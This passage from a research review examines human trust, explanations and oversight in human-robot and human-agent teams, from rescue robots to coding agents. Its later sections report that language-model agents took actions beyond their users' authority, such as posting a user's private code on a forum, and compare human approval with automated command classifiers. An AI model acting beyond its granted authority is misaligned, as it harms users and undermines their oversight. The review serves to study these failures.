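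In another experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed people the possible hazards on the proposed detour. Giving reasons now had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could already get much of what they needed from the map. Showing the age of the report again appeared to make people decide faster and less well. Performance also depended more on individual differences, so the best display for one operator might not suit another.

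### What could reconcile the results

In both studies, people accepted less wrong advice when they saw the agent's reasons, though in the RoboLeader task this held at least when they had little information about the alternative route. The studies conflict most clearly on the fullest displays, but those displays contained very different information. Mercado and colleagues told people what information the agent lacked and which part of the plan this affected. RoboLeader showed how many hours old a report was, and people had to decide whether a six-hour-old report of fog still mattered. A report's age is neither a prediction nor a statement of uncertainty, so the RoboLeader experiment doesn't show that level 3 information is harmful.

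Wright and colleagues suggest that the additional information began to overwhelm participants, but their other measures give this little support. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the age of the report noticed more of their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, and they reported less time pressure (45.8 versus 61.8) and less frustration (34.0 versus 48.5). However, neither of these workload differences met the researchers' stricter threshold for testing several factors at once.

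False reassurance fits these results better than overload does. A recommendation with a time attached may look better supported, even if the time is a reason to doubt it. Similarly, ward managers who saw short reasons for roster changes spent less time looking at the roster. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The choices people faced also differed. Mercado and colleagues let people compare two plans. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people knew only what the researchers had told them about the detour, which was that it was at least as safe as the original route. Accepting it may have seemed like harmless caution, so some of the apparent complacency may have been a reasonable response to the instructions. The instructions cannot explain why the three groups differed, however, because all of them received the same ones.

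A fairer comparison would keep the RoboLeader task but replace the age of the report with a plain warning that the fog may have cleared. None of the studies in Bhaskara's review did this, and their other results are mixed. People monitoring a simulated robot in a squad of soldiers understood it better when the display included predictions, but the improvement was no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty. In a route-planning task, people used more fuel when they saw predictions as well as reasons. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a study of another interface for managing unmanned vehicles, reports that showing uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make the interface less usable.

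The amount of information in a display is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help. The information's relevance to the decision and the operator's ability to compare it with something else matter more. Choosing a display by asking operators which one they like is also risky. In the RoboLeader experiment, people caught the most mistakes when RoboLeader gave only the reason, but they also found it least usable then.

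### Enough trust for the task

More recent work treats trust as something that changes during a mission. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that teams working with mobile robots should aim for sufficient, or "satisficing", trust instead of as much trust as possible. How much is sufficient depends on the task. A team might let a slow rover map an empty building alone, but take closer control of an unreliable drone near civilians.

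If people trust a robot too little for a task, the robot can try to earn more trust, for example by completing easier tasks or explaining a mistake. If they trust it too much, it can warn them about its limits. The team can also reduce the robot's autonomy so that the task requires less trust. In the drone experiment, switching from veto to consent would do this, because a person would then have to approve each classification. But it would help only if that person checked the photograph before approving it.

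Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when a robot should hand over control. They also want robots to estimate people's trust as they work, because questionnaires would interrupt people in an emergency. Movement is one possible signal. In a 2024 experiment by their group, 22 people each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The result is tentative because the sample was small, and matching movements might also show that a person is working closely with a robot, whether or not they trust it.

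Communication failures can damage trust even when the robot has not made a wrong decision. After the researchers deliberately interrupted communication, one participant complained that a robot had not come to help and said that in a real gas leak, "I'd be dead." Webb and Hunt, citing their group's 2025 work, warn that people may lose trust in a robot if they do not understand its actions. This is one reason for ground robots to explain their actions.

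The framework is a proposal, and the evidence so far concerns individual parts of it. Its main difficulty is that people can trust a system enough to cooperate with it without their trust being calibrated. Webb and Hunt suggest that quick decisions and few interventions may indicate high trust, but Wright and colleagues treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. People who also saw the age of RoboLeader's reports trusted it more than those who saw only the reason, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong detours. If the only goal were to keep trust high enough, this result would count as an improvement.

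The system therefore also needs an estimate of how reliable the robot is in the current situation. Webb and Hunt propose reducing trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. But a robot may be least able to estimate its own reliability when it lacks the information that would reveal its mistake. RoboLeader lacked this information when it recommended detours around hazards that had already cleared.

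## Search-and-rescue robots: how much they should explain

The operators in the convoy and vehicle-planning experiments mainly judged an agent's recommendations. In a search-and-rescue team, the person is searching too, so information about the robot can also help them avoid searching a room it has already checked.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports a 2022 online experiment by Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman that tested how much of this information a robot should give and whether it should add its reasons. Seventy-two people each worked with a simulated robot that followed scripted rules. Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured victims and carry them to safety in a set order.

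The robot had four versions. The silent one sent a message only when it needed help. The transparent one reported what it was doing and what it had found, for example that it was going to search a certain room. The explaining one also gave its reasons, for example that this was the nearest unsearched room. The adaptive one gave most reasons only once and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

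Each participant worked with one version in two rounds. In the round with low interdependence, the person and the robot had four victims each and separate drop-off points. In the other round, they shared all eight victims and one drop-off point, so they often had to wait for each other. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask the person for help.

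### What the messages changed

The researchers paused each round twice to ask people what the robot had found, where it was and what it was doing. The table shows the share of these questions people answered correctly and their workload ratings out of 100.

| | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, low interdependence | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Awareness, high interdependence | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |
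| Workload, low interdependence | 39.4 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Workload, high interdependence | 44.6 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 36.7 |

People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood those robots better. Adding reasons to the reports did not significantly increase trust or understanding. Workload did not differ significantly between the versions, so there was no sign that the messages overloaded people.

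Any communication improved awareness when interdependence was low, but when interdependence was high, only the explaining robot produced significantly better awareness than the silent one. This only weakly supports repeating every reason, because the adaptive robot scored just two points lower than the explaining robot.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a robot when they depend on it, which would explain why awareness was higher in the shared task even with the silent robot. But the questions also differed between tasks, and easier questions may account for part of the rise. Two of the eight questions in the shared task were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify. Those answers never changed, and even the silent robot revealed them when it asked for help.

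Explanations also affected how much people relied on the robot, measured as the share of victims that the person found first but the robot rescued. Reliance was higher with the explaining and adaptive robots than with the silent one, and higher with the adaptive robot than with the transparent one. Only the difference between the adaptive and silent robots would clearly remain statistically significant after correcting for the six pairwise comparisons. More reliance was not necessarily better, because the robot moved more slowly than the person.

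Team performance, which combined speed, accuracy and the number of victims rescued, did not differ significantly between the four versions. The researchers' analysis suggests that any effect of better awareness was small. In the shared task, each extra percentage point of awareness went with 0.27 points of team performance, so the explaining robot's 15-point advantage over the silent one would be worth about 4 points. In the divided task, the figure was 0.10, so even a 29-point advantage would be worth only about 3. An experiment with 18 people per version could easily miss effects of that size.

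Trust did not help to predict performance once the analysis included awareness, workload and the number of messages people sent.

### Better predictions but no better teamwork

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) looked at explanations in a more specific situation, when one team member asks another to take over a task. If an agent refuses without saying why, the other person doesn't know whether it is too busy, too far away or less skilled at the task, and each reason calls for a different response.

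The study used a team design pattern called proactive task reassignment. Before starting a task, a team member considers whether a teammate could do it better and, if so, asks that teammate to take it. The teammate accepts or declines based on skill, distance and workload.

The researchers first tested the pattern on teams of five scripted agents that repaired damage on a simulated ship. The agents had exact information about their teammates' skills. Exchanging tasks based on skill cut the average completion time by 46% in an easy scenario and 43% in a difficult one. Agents that also considered distance and workload were somewhat slower, perhaps because they declined too many useful requests.

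In the main experiment, people worked with two scripted agents on the ship task and on a search-and-rescue task. The agents explained their requests and replies in one task but not in the other. Forty-four people took part, and the researchers excluded eight because of technical problems.

Explanations helped people predict when an agent would request, accept or decline a task. Their average score was 0.74 with explanations and 0.59 without, on a scale from −1 to 1. With explanations, they also gave more valid reasons for exchanging tasks (7.67 per person compared with 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often. But explanations didn't make them better at naming the best agent for a task or the best task for an agent.

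The two results can both be true because predicting an agent's reply is different from knowing its skills. The agent-only teams saved time by giving repairs to the agents that could do them fastest. A person who learns that an agent declines requests when it is busy may avoid one pointless message, but that saves much less time than finding the right agent for a long repair. Schadd and colleagues write that explanations improved awareness of teammates' competence, but the study's scores for matching agents to tasks do not support this.

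The evidence that the team did no better is also limited. The paper reports how smooth people found the collaboration and how much effort it took, but not how quickly the human-agent teams finished, so a real difference in completion time could have gone unreported. Explanations did not change the ratings of smoothness. People reported slightly less effort with explanations (10.96 compared with 11.59), but the text describes this difference as non-significant while the results table gives a p-value of 0.012.

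People could also see both agents on the screen throughout. In a collapsed building, where the robot is out of sight, an explanation might be the only way to learn why it has not arrived.

### Matching the detail to the person

If explanations help some people more than others, a robot could vary the amount of detail. Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with 42 people in another simulated rescue task. Zhou thought experienced video gamers might cope with more detailed explanations because earlier research had found that they had better attention and perception.

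Zhou divided people into three levels of expertise, based on how often they played and how well they did in a practice task. Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of detail in explanations to these levels improved the experience of working with the agent. People who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations.

This result does not show that firefighters and beginners need the same explanations. Gaming skill may help someone read a screen quickly, but not judge when a roof is likely to collapse. With 42 people in three groups, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

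Adapting explanations to what a person has already heard looks more promising than adapting them to gaming skill. In the 2022 experiment, the adaptive robot gave most explanations only once, yet people's awareness and trust were about as high as with the robot that repeated them. This suggests that a robot can leave out familiar reasons with little loss, though it does not show that adaptation improves teamwork.

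### When independent decisions help or hinder

Two earlier experiments on robot autonomy seem to give conflicting results about whether a robot should make decisions alone. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) studied a robot that could make and carry out decisions in its team's interest without waiting for a command. People accepted this, saw the robot more as a team member and found it easier to work with. Some evidence also suggested that the robot's autonomy reduced their mental load.

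In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson and colleagues (2012) found that more autonomy could eventually make a team worse. In their task, people and agents collected coloured blocks from rooms in a virtual world and delivered them in a set order. As the agents became more autonomous, people had less to do but found it harder to see what the agents were doing and to plan around them. The designers had added autonomy without support for coordination.

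Interdependence may reconcile the two experiments. If a robot's independent decision saves the person a command without upsetting their plans, autonomy mostly reduces work. But if the person needs to know which block or victim the robot will collect next, the same independence can leave both of them doing the same job. Neither experiment tested this interpretation, and they also differed in other ways. Johnson and several of the same colleagues later developed coactive design, a design method built around this problem.

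Sharing more information does not always help a team. Verhagen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Sun and Miller in a similar block-collecting task, where people and agents had to carry out some actions jointly. Teams did better when the agent shared only its goals than when it also shared everything it knew about the world. A person who knows which block the agent will collect next can avoid fetching the same one, and may not need a list of every block the agent has seen.

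In the 2022 rescue experiment, high interdependence was also associated with lower trust, lower team performance and about five points more workload. But the robot in the shared task was less capable, and people may have trusted it less because it could not carry some of the victims. The results therefore do not clearly show that depending on a robot is harmful.

A later experiment, reported in Verhagen's doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), changed how people worked with the robot but kept its advice the same. Eighty people searched a flooded area with a scripted robot. In one group, the person and the robot could each do every job alone. In the second, the robot cleared obstacles and the person carried victims. In the third, either could do each job alone, but the two finished it four times faster together. In the fourth, they had to do everything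 together.

The robot also forecast the weather and advised people whether to shelter. Its first and third pieces of advice were right. The second time, it predicted light rain and told people to keep working, but the rain was heavy and anyone caught outside lost ten points. The robot then apologised and explained the mistake. People rated their trust out of 5 after each forecast.

| How people and robot worked | After right advice | After wrong advice | After right advice again |
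|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Each had separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 |
| Working together was optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| Working together was required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |

Trust fell in every group after the wrong advice and partly recovered after the next right advice. In the two groups that could or had to work together, it remained significantly below its starting level. Trust in these groups also correlated more strongly with the share of the robot's advice that had been right so far (0.60 and 0.69, versus about 0.4 in the other two groups).

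Verhagen takes this as a first sign that joint work helps people calibrate their trust. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed right advice and ignored wrong advice. A strong correlation shows that trust moved in the right direction, but trust could still have been too high or too low. The experiment also gave people only three forecasts, and Verhagen reports no test of whether the four correlations differed from one another. Still, the result fits the idea that people judge an agent's mistakes more severely when they depend on the agent, even if the mistake is unrelated to their shared work.

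### Firefighting decisions that people might want back

When a robot makes more decisions alone, people need explanations that help them recognise which decisions to take back. The thesis tested this with 72 people in a simulated office fire. A scripted agent searched the building, and some decisions put lives at risk, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. The agent assigned each of these decisions either to itself or to the person, who could override the assignment.

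The agent divided the decisions by estimating how morally sensitive each situation was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Firefighters from Rotterdam had suggested which features mattered, and 54 people had rated example situations. For a rescue where the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the estimate is:

Moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes before the building may collapse

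With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47. A less autonomous version of the agent would leave this decision to the person, as it did with every score above 3.5. A more autonomous version had a limit of 5.0, so it would decide alone. With 20 minutes left, the score rises to 5.47 and both versions would leave the decision to the person.

Everyone worked with both versions. One group saw the situation, the options and the estimated sensitivity. Another also saw how much each feature contributed to the estimate. A third instead saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, such as rescuing a victim or endangering the firefighters.

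People who saw the consequences overruled the agent's division more often than the other two groups, mostly by taking decisions for themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they seemed to overrule it more as the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other groups showed no such rise. With the less autonomous agent, the three groups differed little. This is only weak evidence that explanations of consequences matter more as autonomy increases, because the test for whether the effect of explanations depended on autonomy was not significant.

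The content of the explanations also helps make sense of the result. Knowing that the number of victims added 0.6 to a score helps someone check the calculation, but the risk that firefighters might be trapped gives that person a reason to make the decision. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

People trusted the less autonomous agent more on moral qualities such as sincerity, and overruled it less often. They trusted the competence of both agents about equally. Verhagen concludes that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent, but the direct evidence for this is modest. The less autonomous agent left 71% of decisions to people and the other left 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

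Participants often did not overrule the agent when they could. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with an agent making the decision at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The more autonomous agent made decisions itself up to 5.0, but participants took back only 27% of those between 4.2 and 5.0.

### Putting a number on human control

The firefighting experiment also tried to measure meaningful human control, which the hospital triage studies had assessed mainly through questionnaires and compliance with guidelines. The method came from a discussion with five experts. They argued that good results do not prove that a person was in control, since people in control can make mistakes and a robot that no one controls can still do well by chance. They also considered a missed intervention more serious than an unnecessary one.

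The method gives each person five scores between 0 and 1. A questionnaire measures how much control the person felt they had. Questions during pauses measure how well they followed the situation and understood the agent. The record of their actions shows how often they overruled it appropriately, and a final questionnaire asks how morally responsible they felt. The overall score is the lowest of the five:

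Human control = min(felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate intervention, felt responsibility)

Someone with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 therefore has an overall score of 0.4. Taking the minimum means that a high score for feeling responsible can't make up for not understanding the agent at all. The lowest score also shows what to improve. In the experiment, it was most often the score for understanding the agent.

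Average control was 0.51 with the less autonomous agent and 0.47 with the more autonomous one. This difference was statistically significant, but it comes partly from how the method scores intervention. A person who never intervened got a perfect intervention score with the less autonomous agent, because the method treated that agent's division of decisions as appropriate, but was counted as missing a series of interventions with the more autonomous one. The less autonomous agent's advantage therefore depends partly on accepting 4.2 as the point where people should take over.

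The five scores also lack a common scale. A 0.5 on a questionnaire about feelings is not obviously equal to answering half the questions about the agent correctly, and harder questions would lower the overall score without changing anyone's control. The experts had doubted that anyone could set a minimum for "enough" control. They had also recommended looking at the separate scores as well as the final one, which seems sound, because knowing that a firefighter understands the robot but has no time to intervene is more useful than knowing that the overall score is 0.4.

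### What firefighters asked for

Firefighters in Rotterdam already use remotely controlled robots in buildings that are too dangerous to enter, but smoke makes the robots hard to steer by camera. In discussions for the thesis, firefighters said they wanted more autonomous navigation above all. Automatic recognition of victims mattered less, because they were content to recognise objects themselves. They wanted the robot to map the building as it moved, so that mapping would not delay the mission, and stressed the importance of finding doors.

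They wanted a robot that supported their decisions, left them in active control and explained itself with pictures, rather than a fully autonomous one. Verhagen therefore built a system in which the robot proposes three destinations, the user picks one and the robot drives there. The software selects the three based on travel time, clutter on the route and the distance to doors, victims and obstacles. A chart compares these factors for the best and worst destinations, and the user can hide information they do not need.

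Four non-firefighters tried the system with a small real robot in a mock-up of a burning building, using a blurred camera image. They also steered the robot by joystick, and had up to 15 minutes for each method.

| Median result | Joystick | Robot proposes destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

The new system seemed safer than the joystick but much slower, although four participants are far too few for a reliable comparison. A firefighter might accept a few collisions from a faster system if it helped find twice as many victims. The participants found the new system easier to control and liked receiving suggestions, but most said it took more practice. Two felt limited by having only three destinations to choose from.

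Another 26 people, also not firefighters, watched videos of both methods and rated the new system worse on workload, awareness and usability. Its video was longer (just over five minutes, compared with three), and viewers saw a screen full of information that they could not use or hide. Unlike the people who used the system, they also could not feel how hard the joystick was to control. Ratings from spectators may therefore be a poor guide to how much information a robot's operator needs.

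## Language-model agents: approving plans, steps and commands

The rescue robots could take only a few kinds of action, so their designers knew beforehand which decisions a person might want to make themselves. An agent built on a language model writes its own plan and, depending on its tools, can send emails, spend money or delete files. Its developers have to decide whether users approve the whole plan, each step of it, or only certain commands.

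### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan and step approval with 248 people recruited online. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and worked in a simulation, so nobody's money was at risk. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight.

Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could check each action before it took effect, then approve it, comment on it or replace it. About a quarter could do both, a quarter could do neither, and the rest could do only one. Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. People in a small pilot had seen more risk in the currency, credit card and repair tasks than in the other three.

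The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Agent's plan | No say | Say in execution | Say in plan | Say in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
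| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People with a say in both stages had the highest average, but it was only two points above that of people with no say, and the difference was not significant. Editing the plan helped in the currency-trading task, where the plan needed fixing, but hurt in the alarm task, where the plan was already right. Checking each action helped in the Japan trip task, where the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and some people noticed. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who could have corrected it ended up with a wrong result.

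People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They were less confident in the plans, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution.

### Why flawed plans looked right

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. Half of the agent's plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%.

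The results for each task suggest that most people generally trusted the plans whether or not they were correct. Those who could not edit the plans trusted correct ones 87% of the time and flawed ones 87%, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about zero.

The currency task shows why the flaws were hard to see. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Step 1 of the plan logged in to the account, and step 2 listed both trades. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed a problem, because everything requested was there. But the agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To prevent this, people had to remember the rule from the tutorial and split step 2 in two. They could not add the missing step once the agent had started work.

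The repair plan had a similar problem. Its last step, sending the user the reservation number, sounds helpful, but the agent had no tool for it. In the paper's example, the agent requested the repair a second time instead.

But part of the poor calibration comes from the scoring. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent working alone got the right result with it 78% of the time. The Japan trip plan had the top rating, but the agent alone got the right result only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would usually have been right about the outcome, but the researchers would have counted both judgements as miscalibrated.

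People's trust in the execution matched the actual results about 65% of the time, and having a say in the execution did not improve this. The experiment cannot show whether risk made people more careful, because all three riskier tasks had flawed plans and the other three had correct ones.

Newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But even among plans with the top rating, about a third led to wrong results. In nearly half of those cases, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, as it did with the itinerary. A person who approves only the plan can't catch these errors, because they happen after approval.

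### How programmers supervise a coding agent

People who use agents for their own work can decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they do this with Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company sells. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time of the study, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

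People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not show that people catch more mistakes. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who use a tool hundreds of times within a few months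 may also differ from those who try it briefly, so the figures do not prove that experience changes behaviour.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval.

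In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several people interviewed for the study did not always read the reasoning that agents displayed, because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company sees the low figure as a sign that many people approve the requests without reading them.

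Neither percentage shows whether people rejected the right things. Most commands are routine, so a careful person might also reject only a few. Someone who rejects a plan may have found a mistake or changed their mind about what they want. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people often made good plans worse. Still, many users clearly find the requests a nuisance. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

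Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier meant to block destructive, irreversible or out-of-bounds actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

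The published totals also show how little the testers would have added to the check.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

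Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those with shorter sessions.

The exact figures are open to doubt. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so some of the check's advantage may come from blocking too much. But the gap is very large. Even if people's catch rate tripled when they worked on their own projects, it would be about 41%, less than half the check's rate.

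Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favors the automated check but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so they may have been doing different kinds of work.

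People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday actions. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of those seven, while an automated reviewer blocked roughly 54%.

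The most likely reason for the difference is that unwanted actions were common in Yan's experiment and participants made only 18 decisions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to how people use a coding agent. Yan's participants also reviewed everyday actions, such as spending money or sending a message, and had judged examples of each kind beforehand.

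A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw fewer requests (10.9 on average instead of 18) but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. Fewer requests were therefore not enough to make people judge them well.

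### When an agent exceeds its authority

An action can be unwanted even if it does no damage. In the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues, all 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without letting them confirm it, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the email.

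High stakes alone did not make the students want to be asked first. In another task, OpenClaw identified which version of an assignment to submit and checked whether anything was missing, so a mistake could have affected a grade. On average, the students rated their wish to be asked first at 2.40 out of 5, about half their rating for the email task. They also trusted the agent more than in the email task (3.80 compared with 3.10). The agent only gave an opinion on the assignment, and the student could open the file before submitting it.

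The study cannot show whether the email was different because it reached another person or because it could not be undone. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the students were reacting to a version of OpenClaw that showed no preview. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews before the agent acts, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed the authority their users give them. They developed 44 documented cases into 286 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to find out why some code would not compile and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted the user's sensitive code on the forum.

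Four recent models each did every task with two levels of reasoning and three kinds of software for running the agent, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning level and software to 26.6% for the worst. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall (19.1% compared with 19.3%). Agents exceeded their authority about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%).

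Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user can expect an agent to take an unauthorised action in one task out of five. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressures such as vague instructions or a tempting shortcut, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

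Agents took unauthorised actions at similar rates whether or not the actions would do direct harm. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action would do harm and 20.8% when it would not, which was not a significant difference. A check like Anthropic's, which looks for destructive, irreversible or out-of-bounds commands, could therefore easily allow a harmless action that the user never authorised.

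Agents that asked the user a question before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the reasoning level, the software and the type of task. But asking may not have caused it, since an agent might be more likely to ask when the limits of its authority are easier to notice. The "user" was also a language model, instructed to refuse any listed unauthorised action that the agent proposed. Real users are much less strict, as the 133 approvals in Yan's experiment show.

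### Where confirmation does most good

Approving a plan is most useful when the plan contains choices that depend on what the user wants, because the user can then add information the agent lacks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

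This depends on the person knowing the subject. Only 15% of sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended with clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of those in which the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. These figures come from a language model's reading of the sessions and do not isolate the effect of approving plans.

Mistakes in how an agent will carry out a plan are hard to spot from the plan alone. He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's intended action beside each step. In the currency task, people would then have seen a single purchase beside a step that described two trades. This could make such errors much easier to spot, but the researchers have not tested it.

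Checking an agent's work partway through also helps on long tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a mathematical model to decide when 48 participants should check an agent's work. These intermediate checks cut the time participants needed by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred them.

Checking partway through a task can save time because the agent has less work to redo. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in a ten-step task, equally likely at any step, and has to redo everything from that point. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 5.5 steps on average. If the user also checks after step five, the average falls to three. The extra check is worthwhile if the user notices the mistake and the check takes less time than the work it saves. A good time to check is after the agent has turned a general intention into a specific choice, as when the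 agent in He and colleagues' experiment had picked an itinerary but had not yet booked the hotels.

Confirmation still matters most just before an action that affects other people or can't be undone, but such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each, or 40 actions in total. If the same percentage applied there, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every three sessions, rather than the 40 times per session needed to confirm every action. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different products and relies on a model to judge which actions are irreversible.

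According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks.

For routine commands, an automated check seems better than asking a person each time, provided it does not block too much useful work. The user can still interrupt the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

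Asking less often will not help much if people cannot judge what they are approving. Participants in Yan's experiment saw about 40% fewer requests when they set their own rules, yet they let more unwanted actions through. A request to "send email" gives the user little to check unless it shows the recipient and the full text, which the user can compare with what they intended.

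## Design rules for matching an agent to its users

Researchers have proposed general rules for what an agent should do alone, when it should ask and what it should explain. Most of these rules come from expert reasoning, and few experiments have tested whether following them makes a team work better.

To compare the rules, suppose a hospital doctor falls ill and an agent has to move the next day's 40 appointments. The agent needs to find free slots, judge which patients cannot wait and get patients to agree to new times. Moving a routine check-up is easy to undo, but postponing the wrong appointment could delay a cancer diagnosis.

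### Planning who depends on whom

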